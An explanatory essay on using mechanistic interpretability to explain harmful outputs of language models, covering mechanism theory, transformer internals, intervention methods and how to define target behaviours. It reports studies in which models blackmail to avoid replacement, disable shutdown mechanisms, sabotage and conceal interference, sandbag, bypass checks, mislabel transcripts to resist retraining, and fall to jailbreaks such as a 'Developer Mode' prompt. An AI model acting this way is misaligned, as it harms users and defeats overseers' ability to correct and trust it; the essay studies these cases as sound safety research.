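# Explaining a neural network's harmful output through its internal mechanism

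## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what a neural network offers it

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts inside a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour being explained. Biologists explain the heartbeat and the making of proteins this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of artificial intelligence research, try to do the same for artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers through many small corrections on examples. Because no engineer writes down how the finished network will do its task, nobody can find the reason for a harmful output by reading the code.

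In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for internal states that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One behaviour they examined was reward hacking, in which a model gets a task marked as passed without doing what the task asked for. This case raises the question of why the model cheated.

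One kind of answer to why the model cheated cites only the input. An investigator might show that the cheating depended on one sentence of the prompt. That is useful to know, but it leaves open what the sentence set off inside the network. Another kind of answer cites a regularity, such as the model cheating more often on one type of task than on another. Regularities support forecasts, but even an excellent forecast may explain nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but does not cause it.

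A mechanistic explanation would go further and trace the process from prompt to cheating through the states in between. The Anthropic study supplies part of such an explanation. The Decoder reported that the model cheated more often when the researchers strengthened an internal state associated with desperation, and less often when they strengthened one associated with calm. In some runs with the desperation state strengthened, the model's written reasoning looked methodical and calm while it cheated, so someone who read only the text would have missed the state. To describe the whole mechanism, researchers still need to find out what in an ordinary prompt produces the state, which parts of the network respond to it, and how those responses lead to the text that cheats.

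CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that highlighting the label as the decisive region of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found neurons, single units of the network, that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Given such neurons, we should expect this mistake, which ordinary reliability testing had not predicted, and similar mistakes that nobody has tried to produce yet.

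### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The account of mechanism used here comes from philosophers of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the electrical state of the second cell. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The description must include both, because an entity brings about a change only through what it does. They remark that pneumonia is cured by what penicillin does, not by penicillin as such. They also ask for continuity. In a mechanism written as A → B → C,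 each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can spell out marks a gap in the explanation.

In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen emphasise function, defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax and its valves block the return flow, all with the right timing. They use this definition to argue against the older view that explaining an event means bringing it under a law. Biologists, they write, "explain why by explaining how". For example, cells use oxygen to make ATP, the molecule in which they store energy, at a ratio that never exceeds one to three. Even if this limit counts as a law, it only describes what happens. The explanation is that the main step that forms ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions.

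Later definitions are broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares the main ones and ends with a minimal version from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. Glennan drops the requirement that a mechanism work regularly, so it may work only once, and the requirement that it have a function. Both changes suit the study of harmful outputs, because a model may give a dangerous answer once in a thousand runs, and the answer need not serve any function.

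A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the target behaviour, which is the output or pattern of outputs to be explained. A part that belongs to the mechanism is called a component. Until a test shows whether a part belongs, it is called a candidate component.

Organisation is essential to this definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a pile of sand with a clock. Rearranging the grains does not change the pile's mass, which is the sum of their masses, but swapping the clock's wheels stops it. Even a complete and correct list of the parts that matter for a harmful output therefore does not describe a mechanism, because it leaves out how they are organised.

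The philosopher Carl Craver's diagram of a mechanism has become standard. At the top is the whole system, S, engaged in some behaviour, ψ. Below it are the parts, X₁, X₂ and so on, each with its own activity, φ₁, φ₂, and arrows between them. The behaviour at the top determines which parts belong in the diagram, since every mechanism is a mechanism of something. Each part can also become the top of a further diagram. For example, a nerve cell's firing is a single activity in an account of memory, but it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this to neural networks and conclude that no single level of description is uniquely the mechanistic one.

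### Causing and constituting

A balloon left near a heater swells. One explanation is that the air around it became warmer. Another is that the molecules inside it are moving faster and hitting the rubber harder. The warmer air is a separate, earlier cause of the swelling, while the molecules' faster, harder impacts are what the swelling consists of at a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this distinction to Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 separated etiological explanations, which give the history of a phenomenon, from constitutive ones, which give its inner workings.

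The causes of a network's harmful answer include the prompt and, further back, the training data and the corrections that shaped the network. None of these is part of the process that turns the prompt into the answer, but the internal states that arise between the two are. Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a behaviour when the part's activity is some of what makes up that behaviour. Being inside the system is not enough. The dye in a balloon's rubber, for example, is part of the balloon but has nothing to do with its swelling. How to test for constitutive relevance is contested.

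In a network, it is easy to confuse the causes of a behaviour with its parts, because the parts also cause one another. A state early in the computation causes a later one, and both are parts of the transformation of prompt into answer. Specifying the target behaviour exactly avoids this confusion. If the behaviour is only the final word, everything before that word belongs to its causal history, but if it is the whole process from the prompt to that word, the states in between are its parts.

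### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe as a set of parallel streams. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through a series of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

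$$x_{\text{next}} = x + a + m$$

Here $x$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. Because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, much later layers can still use what an early layer added.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. An MLP works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

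In one well-studied example, two heads work together. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an earlier head has recorded in the stream at "sat" that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", a later head, which researchers call an induction head, finds that record and copies information from "sat", making "sat" more likely as the next token. This example has parts, activities, and an organisation in which order is essential, because the later head would find no record to match if it came first.

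After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_i$, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A separate procedure then picks a token, often at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The whole computation runs again for each new token, so a harmful answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds.

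A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input: the contents of the stream, the outputs of heads, and the values of neurons. A mechanism for a particular output involves both the weights and the activations.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what information a network uses, an investigator has to intervene, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal state and seeing what else changes. Reading the activations is not enough. A common technique, probing, trains a small separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, but the classifier can succeed even if the network doesn't use that property. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover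 the word from the ripples, although the pond makes no use of it.

Here $M(x)$ is a measure of the output on input $x$, such as the probability of a dangerous answer, and $h$ is the activation of a candidate component. The notation $h \leftarrow c$ means that the investigator overwrites $h$ with the value $c$ while the network runs.

Ablation removes the candidate's contribution by setting it to a neutral value $h_0$, such as zero or its average over many inputs:

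$$\text{effect} = M(x) - M(x;\ h \leftarrow h_0)$$

A large effect suggests that the behaviour depended on that activity. Neuroscientists reason the same way from brain injuries and face the same difficulty. When many units share a task, damage to one disturbs the others, so it is hard to infer a unit's role from the effects of losing it.

Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces a state with another state that the network itself has produced. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capitals. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Now run the German prompt again, but at one chosen component insert the stored activation from the French run:

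$$\text{effect} = M(x_{\text{Ger}};\ h \leftarrow h(x_{\text{Fr}})) - M(x_{\text{Ger}})$$

A suitable $M$ here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". If the patch raises $M$, the component carries information about the country and later parts of the network use it. An investigator can repeat the procedure over many components to map where the network carries the difference between the two prompts. The same method can be used to study harmful output by comparing a prompt that the model refuses with one that it answers dangerously.

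Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to an activation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and researchers often take such a direction to represent a concept. The experiments on desperation and calm used directions of this kind. Steering shows that pushing the activations along a direction can change the network's behaviour, but it does not by itself show that the activations move in that direction, or as far, without steering.

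### Complete access, little understanding

An investigator can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network without measurement error and repeat experiments exactly, which a biologist cannot do with an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Such a physicist would still not know from this alone why it rained on a particular day, and access to a network's weights and activations likewise does not by itself explain its output.

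A complete record of the numbers doesn't explain the output either. A language model can be written out as a single mathematical function that predicts each set of next-token probabilities without error. Millière and Buckner argue that this function would not explain anything about the network's behaviour in a given situation, and they call the belief that it would the re-description fallacy. For example, "it multiplied matrices" is true of both a dangerous answer and a polite refusal, so it cannot explain why the network produced one rather than the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point in terms of compression. An explanation uses regularities in the raw record to describe it more briefly. Brevity alone is not enough, though, because a zip file is shorter than the original but does not help anyone understand it.

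Kästner and Crook's main example, Chris Olah and colleagues' study of the image classifier InceptionV1, illustrates a useful compression. The researchers wanted to know how the network detects curves. They generated images that strongly excited each neuron in the early layers, sorted the neurons into families by what excited them, and traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. To test the rival idea that the neurons respond to particular curved objects rather than curves in general, they showed the network artificial curves with different fills and colours. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand according to the proposed design, and it responded much as the original did. More than 50,000 weights carry out a procedure that can be described in a few sentences: detectors of simple edges feed detectors of short lines, which feed detectors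 of longer lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.

Drawing on the study, Kästner and Crook argue that much work on explainable AI divides the problem up and supplies a separate tool for each situation. One tool shows which features of the input weighed most in a decision, and another shows what change to the input would have reversed it. Each result can be right but remain unconnected to the others, just as scalp electrodes record voltages without revealing the brain's anatomy. Even many such findings together don't explain how the system works as a whole, which one needs to know to predict what it will do in untested situations. They propose a coordinated investigation, modelled on the life sciences, that breaks the system's behaviour down into sub-tasks, finds the parts that perform them, and puts the parts back together.

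The argument is more persuasive about the limits of isolated findings than about the need to explain a whole network. Curve detection is a small job in the first layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and studying it did not explain the rest of the network. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that some tools are enough to explain particular instances of behaviour, and that a useful explanation need not cover every weight. It is reasonable to expect an investigator explaining one harmful output to connect the parts of the network that produce it, but not to explain the rest.

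### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic interpretability from related work by defining its explanations of neural networks as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual sense, if an experiment could show it to be wrong.

A causal-mechanistic explanation proceeds step by step from cause to effect without gaps, much as Machamer and colleagues required. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, where neither explains the other. It also excludes appeals to purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and to general laws, such as "metals expand when heated".

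An explanation is ontic if the entities in it really exist. A story in which the aether pushes a bottle and the bottle pushes a pen off the desk has the right step-by-step form, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. The corresponding risk for networks is a neat diagram whose boxes match nothing in the model. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would add that people do the explaining, not the mechanism itself, and that the descriptions and diagrams they use can be mistaken.

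A running neural network is a process in a computer, so it can be treated as having real parts. Overwriting a stored activation changes what the computer does next, and nobody can intervene on a theorem in that way. This is open to doubt because Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks mathematical objects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists relations of mathematical necessity among the things that are not mechanisms. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, answers this doubt by treating neurons as abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the physical hardware. Rabiza assumes this more than he argues for it, but it is enough here.

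Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use explanatory faithfulness as a standard of success. This standard rests on their view that a trained network's internal structure already holds an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Matching only the final output is a weaker achievement, because a table of prompts and answers could reproduce everything a model does on those prompts without describing any of the computation.

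The remaining condition, that the explanation be model-level, limits what it can cover. In their usage, the model is the network that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. The procedure that picks a token, the tools the software can call, and any other models it consults belong to the surrounding system. Suppose a model gives a three per cent probability to a token that opens a dangerous answer, and the random draw selects it. A mechanistic explanation can show why the probability was three per cent and not close to zero, but not why the draw selected that token. It leaves out more of the causes when agents search the web, run code and exchange messages with other agents, because their harmful acts depend on many draws and on events outside the network.

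## Choosing and describing the harmful behaviour

In Craver's diagram, the behaviour at the top determines which parts belong below it. For the heart's pumping, the parts include the muscle that contracts, while for its thumping sound they are mostly the valves.

For a neural network, too, "the model did something harmful" is too vague a description to guide the search for the relevant internal states. Williams and colleagues, citing Craver and fellow philosopher Lindley Darden, say that the search for a mechanism usually begins by characterising the phenomenon. They add that purely behavioural experiments stay useful afterwards, because the way a system fails in unusual cases helps to rule out some possible mechanisms.

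An investigator has to decide whether the target behaviour is one output or a tendency, what to compare it with, in how much detail to describe it, and what to measure.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave sixteen models from several developers the role of "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company. Alex could read the company's emails and send its own. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair, and that the company would replace Alex with another model that same day. In some versions, the prompt also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, while the emails showed the company turning towards a "global perspective".

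The researchers made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the board could not be reached. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. Each rate below is the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail. Because the scenario was designed to produce blackmail, these rates do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

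| Model | Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Threat alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

These models date from 2025. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

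### One output or a tendency

An investigator could try to explain one blackmail email or Claude Opus 4's tendency to send such emails. An explanation of one email concerns the internal states that arose while the model wrote it. The tendency is a rate over many runs, so its explanation must cover what those runs have in common.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue for starting with a single jailbreak, a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. They argue that different jailbreaks may work by strengthening or weakening different representations inside the model, and that a jailbreak that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. Several earlier studies had given one explanation for all jailbreaks, such as that they weaken the model's internal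 representation of harmfulness. Kumar and Ahuja instead take one successful jailbreak and look for the smallest set of changes to the model's internal states that makes it refuse again. In a version of Llama, Meta's open model, about six changes were enough on average. The resulting explanation is specific to that jailbreak and may not apply to others.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies by measuring how twelve features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, affect unsanctioned behaviour. Results like these show which circumstances a mechanism has to respond to, but not what happens inside the network when it responds.

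Even someone who wants to explain a single output should run the prompt many times, because one run can't show whether the output is typical or a fluke. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows a true rate of up to about 16%. With none in 100 runs, the limit falls to about 4%. The zeros in the table are therefore good evidence that blackmail is rare under those conditions, but they don't show that it never happens.

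### Choosing a contrast case

"Why did the model blackmail Johnson?" leaves out half of the question, because it doesn't say what the model might have done instead, or under what other circumstances. The contrast case fills this gap. It is a similar situation in which the target behaviour does not occur, or occurs much less often. If $r(c)$ is the rate of the behaviour in condition $c$, and $c'$ is the contrast case, then the thing to be explained is the difference:

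$$\Delta = r(c) - r(c')$$

In the table, removing the goal conflict lowers the rate from 96% to 86% for Claude Opus 4 and from 80% to 0% for GPT-4.1. The two models may send similar emails, but an explanation for GPT-4.1 has to include how the network uses the conflicting goal, while an explanation for Claude Opus 4 could nearly leave it out.

The same behaviour in the same model can also need different explanations depending on the contrast case. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked models to improve an email in which a company in Myanmar sought money from investors. According to a legal review in the company's files, its main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding its concerns to the email, although the user had asked only for a compelling pitch.

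Removing the ethically troubling material from the review lowers the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. If this version of the task is the contrast case, the explanation should cover how the network detects that material and how detecting it leads to the warning.

With the same legal review, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board and in 11% when it went to landlords. The ethical material was identical in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference. Singh and colleagues think that the recipient's financial stake matters, because a reporter (29%) and a regulator (23%) also received far fewer disclosures than the board. In activation patching, copying states from the run without the ethical material should show where the network carries that material, while copying states from the landlord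 run should show where it carries information about the recipient.

The features that the two cases share also matter. When Singh and colleagues changed only the country, from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate stayed the same. After they had removed several stronger reasons for disclosure, the same change lowered it from 18% to 13%. The drop is small, but it suggests that strong causes can mask a weak one, so an investigator who changes one thing at a time may wrongly conclude that the weak cause has no effect. It can also be hard to tell what an edit to a prompt has changed. Deleting a paragraph about surveillance removes an ethical concern, but it also makes the document shorter and less alarming in tone.

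### How finely to describe the behaviour

In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security alert and told Johnson's wife about his affair, rather than threatening Johnson. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee about the affair. Neither message is strictly blackmail, because neither offers silence in return for anything.

If the target behaviour is "threatens to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancels the replacement", these runs can serve as contrast cases, and the explanation should show why the model threatened Johnson instead of simply exposing him. If the target behaviour is "uses the affair to prevent the replacement", these runs are further examples of it, and the explanation must cover what made the model use the affair at all.

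A coarse description can hide differences between models. Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would interfere with an AI experiment at a fictional project. In their main example, the project lead had already overruled the agent's objection to the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. Gemini hid what it had done in 11 of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 told the team every time. "Interferes without permission" describes both models fairly well, but an investigator who wants to know why a model conceals its sabotage needs a description that distinguishes hidden from open interference, and the open cases are good ones for comparison.

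A description of the behaviour can also be too specific. An explanation of why a blackmail email began with one word rather than another would include many internal states involved in grammar and tone. These states help produce the sentence, but most would have been just as active in a polite email.

### When to split a category and when to merge cases

"Harmful" is a judgement about what an output does to people, not about how the network produced it, so two harmful outputs may have little in common inside the network.

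In another test by Lynch and colleagues, a fictional founder, Marcus, is closing his company and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs GPT-5.5 altered the company's records so that the payment disappeared. In another run it sent facts from Marcus's laptop to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures, since the model should have refused to help and done nothing more. They call the first kind harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, and the second agentic misalignment, in which it follows a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. Since the model is too obedient in the first case and not obedient enough in the second, researchers should not assume that the same mechanism causes both.

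"Safe" is also a poor category. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in small text-based worlds, including one that checked whether an agent would allow an interruption. Some agents scored well on the hidden safety measure only because they had misunderstood the environment.

Craver and Darden's *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013) describes two mistakes in categorising phenomena: lumping together phenomena that have different mechanisms, and splitting up a phenomenon that has only one. Psychologists, for instance, treated memory as a single ability until they met patients who could learn new skills without remembering that they had practised them. If one kind of case can be disrupted without affecting another, there is reason to split the category.

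Kumar and Ahuja cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. In an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, the model's internal states correctly marked the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The description "answers a dangerous request" therefore covers at least two problems. The network may not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful and answer anyway. A fix for the first problem might not fix the second.

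Emergent misalignment is a reason to consider treating seemingly separate harmful behaviours as one. It occurs when a model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in many unrelated ways, from giving bad medical advice to making hostile remarks about humans. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, traced this broad misbehaviour in the open model Qwen2.5-32B to one direction in its activations. When they added the direction to a second model that shared only its early training with the first, that model also became broadly misaligned, at a rate of 2.83%. This rate is low, and whether harmful training brings the direction into use depends on the training method. Still, if one intervention produces many kinds of misbehaviour, it makes sense to look for a shared mechanism.

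All this evidence comes from looking inside networks, but an investigator has to describe the behaviour before doing that, so the first description has to be provisional. When in doubt, it is safer to begin with a narrow category. Dividing the behaviour too finely mostly adds work, but grouping different behaviours together can hide a cause. If an internal state promotes one kind of harmful answer and suppresses another, its average effect across both may be close to zero.

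### Misalignment or mistake

Suppose a company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was evading oversight on purpose, it will probably find a way around the filter.

Researchers use the term model forensics for the attempt to tell misalignment from mistakes. They count a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that the action went against what the user intended and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Saying that a system "knew" something need not imply that it has experiences, since researchers in the field treat a model's motivations as simple factors that help to explain its behaviour across many situations.

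*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, sets out a procedure with two steps. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, and then test the hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment. The same team also collected ten cases in which an alarming action turned out to have a benign explanation. Several of them show how misleading a first description can be:

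- Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in them. This looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model, and that its training had taught it to ignore such text.
- Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.
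- Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one particular tool after that tool had stopped working properly. It kept to the rule when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.
- DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test after reading about the consequences of scoring too well. It had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform.

"Benign" is too generous a description of some of the ten cases. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed, and Anthropic traced this to an excessive drive to reach the user's goal. This explanation rules out malice, but a model that knows the user would object and goes ahead anyway to finish the task is misaligned by the definition above.

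In the team's study of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, the researchers asked the model to add an automatic type check to a software library and then commit a small file, that is, save it to the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

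If the model was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors. The workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

A rival hypothesis was that the model had misread the task and concluded that it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have said that leaving them was right when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. This result is weaker than it looks, because the model's answers can depend heavily on who is acting. In a test from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. It called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked in a continuation of its own run, and never when they asked in the third person. The third-person check could therefore miss a misreading that arises only in the middle of a task.

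The last prediction was that a misaligned model, knowing that the developer would disapprove, might try to hide what it had done. The researchers let the model choose whether a reviewer would get a narrow view of its work that would miss the workaround or a broad one that would expose it. It did not choose the narrow view more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. But they warned that the model might have realised it was being tested, misunderstood the choice, or had some other reason not to hide the workaround.

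"Lazy" still describes behaviour, without identifying any part of the network or what that part does. But the study gives an investigator looking for the mechanism a much more useful starting point than the report that Kimi sometimes bypasses checks. The target behaviour is now a workaround that becomes more frequent as the remaining work grows, and the natural contrast case is the same task with only a few errors to fix.

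### What the blackmail results say about motive

Hopman and colleagues found that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 depended heavily on one instruction in the prompt, which was to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When they removed this instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

Any explanation of the 86% must therefore include how the network responds to that instruction. The two prompts also make a good contrast case because they differ by a single instruction.

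Even so, the model may have had a tendency to preserve itself. An instruction to think about its ability to go on pursuing its goals could be what triggers such a tendency, and 18% is still a high rate of blackmail. Encouragement to reflect also isn't enough on its own to produce blackmail. Anthropic prompted the models to deliberate in every version of its test, and no model attempted blackmail in the version without a threat or a goal conflict.

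Anthropic's researchers were unsure why models blackmailed when replacement was the only threat. They suspected a mixture of a drive for self-preservation, faulty reasoning that the company would be better off keeping the model, and distrust of the set-up. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which suggests that the blackmail had other causes.

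LawAI, which studies law and AI, takes a firmer view. It does not claim that the models have "true" intentions, but it argues that the transcripts leave little doubt that they acted with the equivalent of a guilty mind, and that their behaviour is best understood as a response to the threat of replacement. Some transcripts support this reading. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called using the affair "risky and unethical" before going ahead.

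The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the line between misalignment and mistake depends on what the model knew, while Hopman and colleagues' result is mainly about what it was trying to achieve. A model that recognised blackmail as wrong and did it anyway, because its prompt had pushed it towards drastic action, would be misaligned by the definition above even if self-preservation played no part.

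Alternatively, the models may have blackmailed because they thought the scenario was a game. Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea, though not decisively. The model's own answer determined which group each run fell into, so whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail.

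### What to measure

*Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models and includes a checklist for describing a target behaviour. Under this checklist, researchers should define the behaviour in one to three sentences, in measurable terms, and list two to five other explanations for the same pattern, such as role-play or confusion. For the blackmail test, a definition might be "The model sends Johnson a message that makes its silence about the affair depend on his cancelling the replacement." The experiment also needs a way to measure this behaviour, such as a keyword search, another model's judgement, or the probability of a word. This measure is the $M(x)$ in the formulas for ablation and patching, and in practice it is what the investigator will explain. If $M$ doesn't match the behaviour, the investigator may find the mechanism of something else.

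Many studies of refusal look only at the first token of the answer, because generating whole answers is slow and an investigator may want to test thousands of interventions. Kumar and Ahuja take this shortcut. They compare the model's probabilities for the first token after the original request, which it refuses, with the probabilities after the jailbreak, and search for changes to the internal states that bring the second set closer to the first. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

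$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ after the refused request, and $q_i$ is its probability after the jailbreak, including any changes made so far. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The shortcut fails when a refusal and a harmful answer begin with the same word. One jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja examined told the model to reply in "Developer Mode". The model opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then added a second reply that did fulfil it. Another jailbreak asked for a sonnet, a piece of prose and a limerick, with the dangerous request hidden in the prose. It also asked for the pieces to be numbered with Roman numerals, so the answer began with "I", just like "I cannot". In both cases the divergence between the safe and harmful answers is very small from the start. The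 method therefore has almost no difference to work with, and a score based on the first token wrongly counts the harmful answer as a refusal.

Kumar and Ahuja found that the first words matched in 102 of 1,018 pairs of prompts (10.0%) for Llama and in 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The matches were concentrated in a few types of jailbreak, so researchers can usually tell in advance when not to trust the shortcut. Kumar and Ahuja also had an automatic grader judge complete answers for 50 of the Llama prompts. Their method still beat the two older methods they compared it with, so the shortcut seems good enough for ranking methods, but an investigator explaining a single jailbreak should read the whole answer.

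Whether a model behaves harmfully can also depend on the format of the test. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a model that gives safe answers to open-ended questions but fails to pick the safe option when the same questions are multiple choice. A mechanism found with one format may not explain behaviour in the other.

Another language model usually grades complete answers, and it can mislabel them. Kumar and Ahuja noticed that their grader tended to label some harmful answers of the sonnet-and-limerick kind as harmless. Lynch and colleagues found a more troubling bias. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behaviour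 out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary material, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

The researchers made the description of the behaviour more exact by adding a definition under which refusing, delaying or questioning an instruction all count as non-compliance, even for ethical reasons. This reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to.

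## Deciding where the explanation starts and stops

The causes of a blackmail email written by a model include the model's reasoning, the prompt and its training, as well as the email program and the computer's memory. An investigator who has chosen a target behaviour and a contrast case still has to decide which of these to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that mechanisms do not necessarily come "pre-packaged" in nature, and that their boundaries depend on what is relevant to the phenomenon. For a neural network, the investigator has to decide how far back in time to go, whether to include the model's tools and written reasoning or only the network itself, and at what level of detail the parts no longer need explaining.

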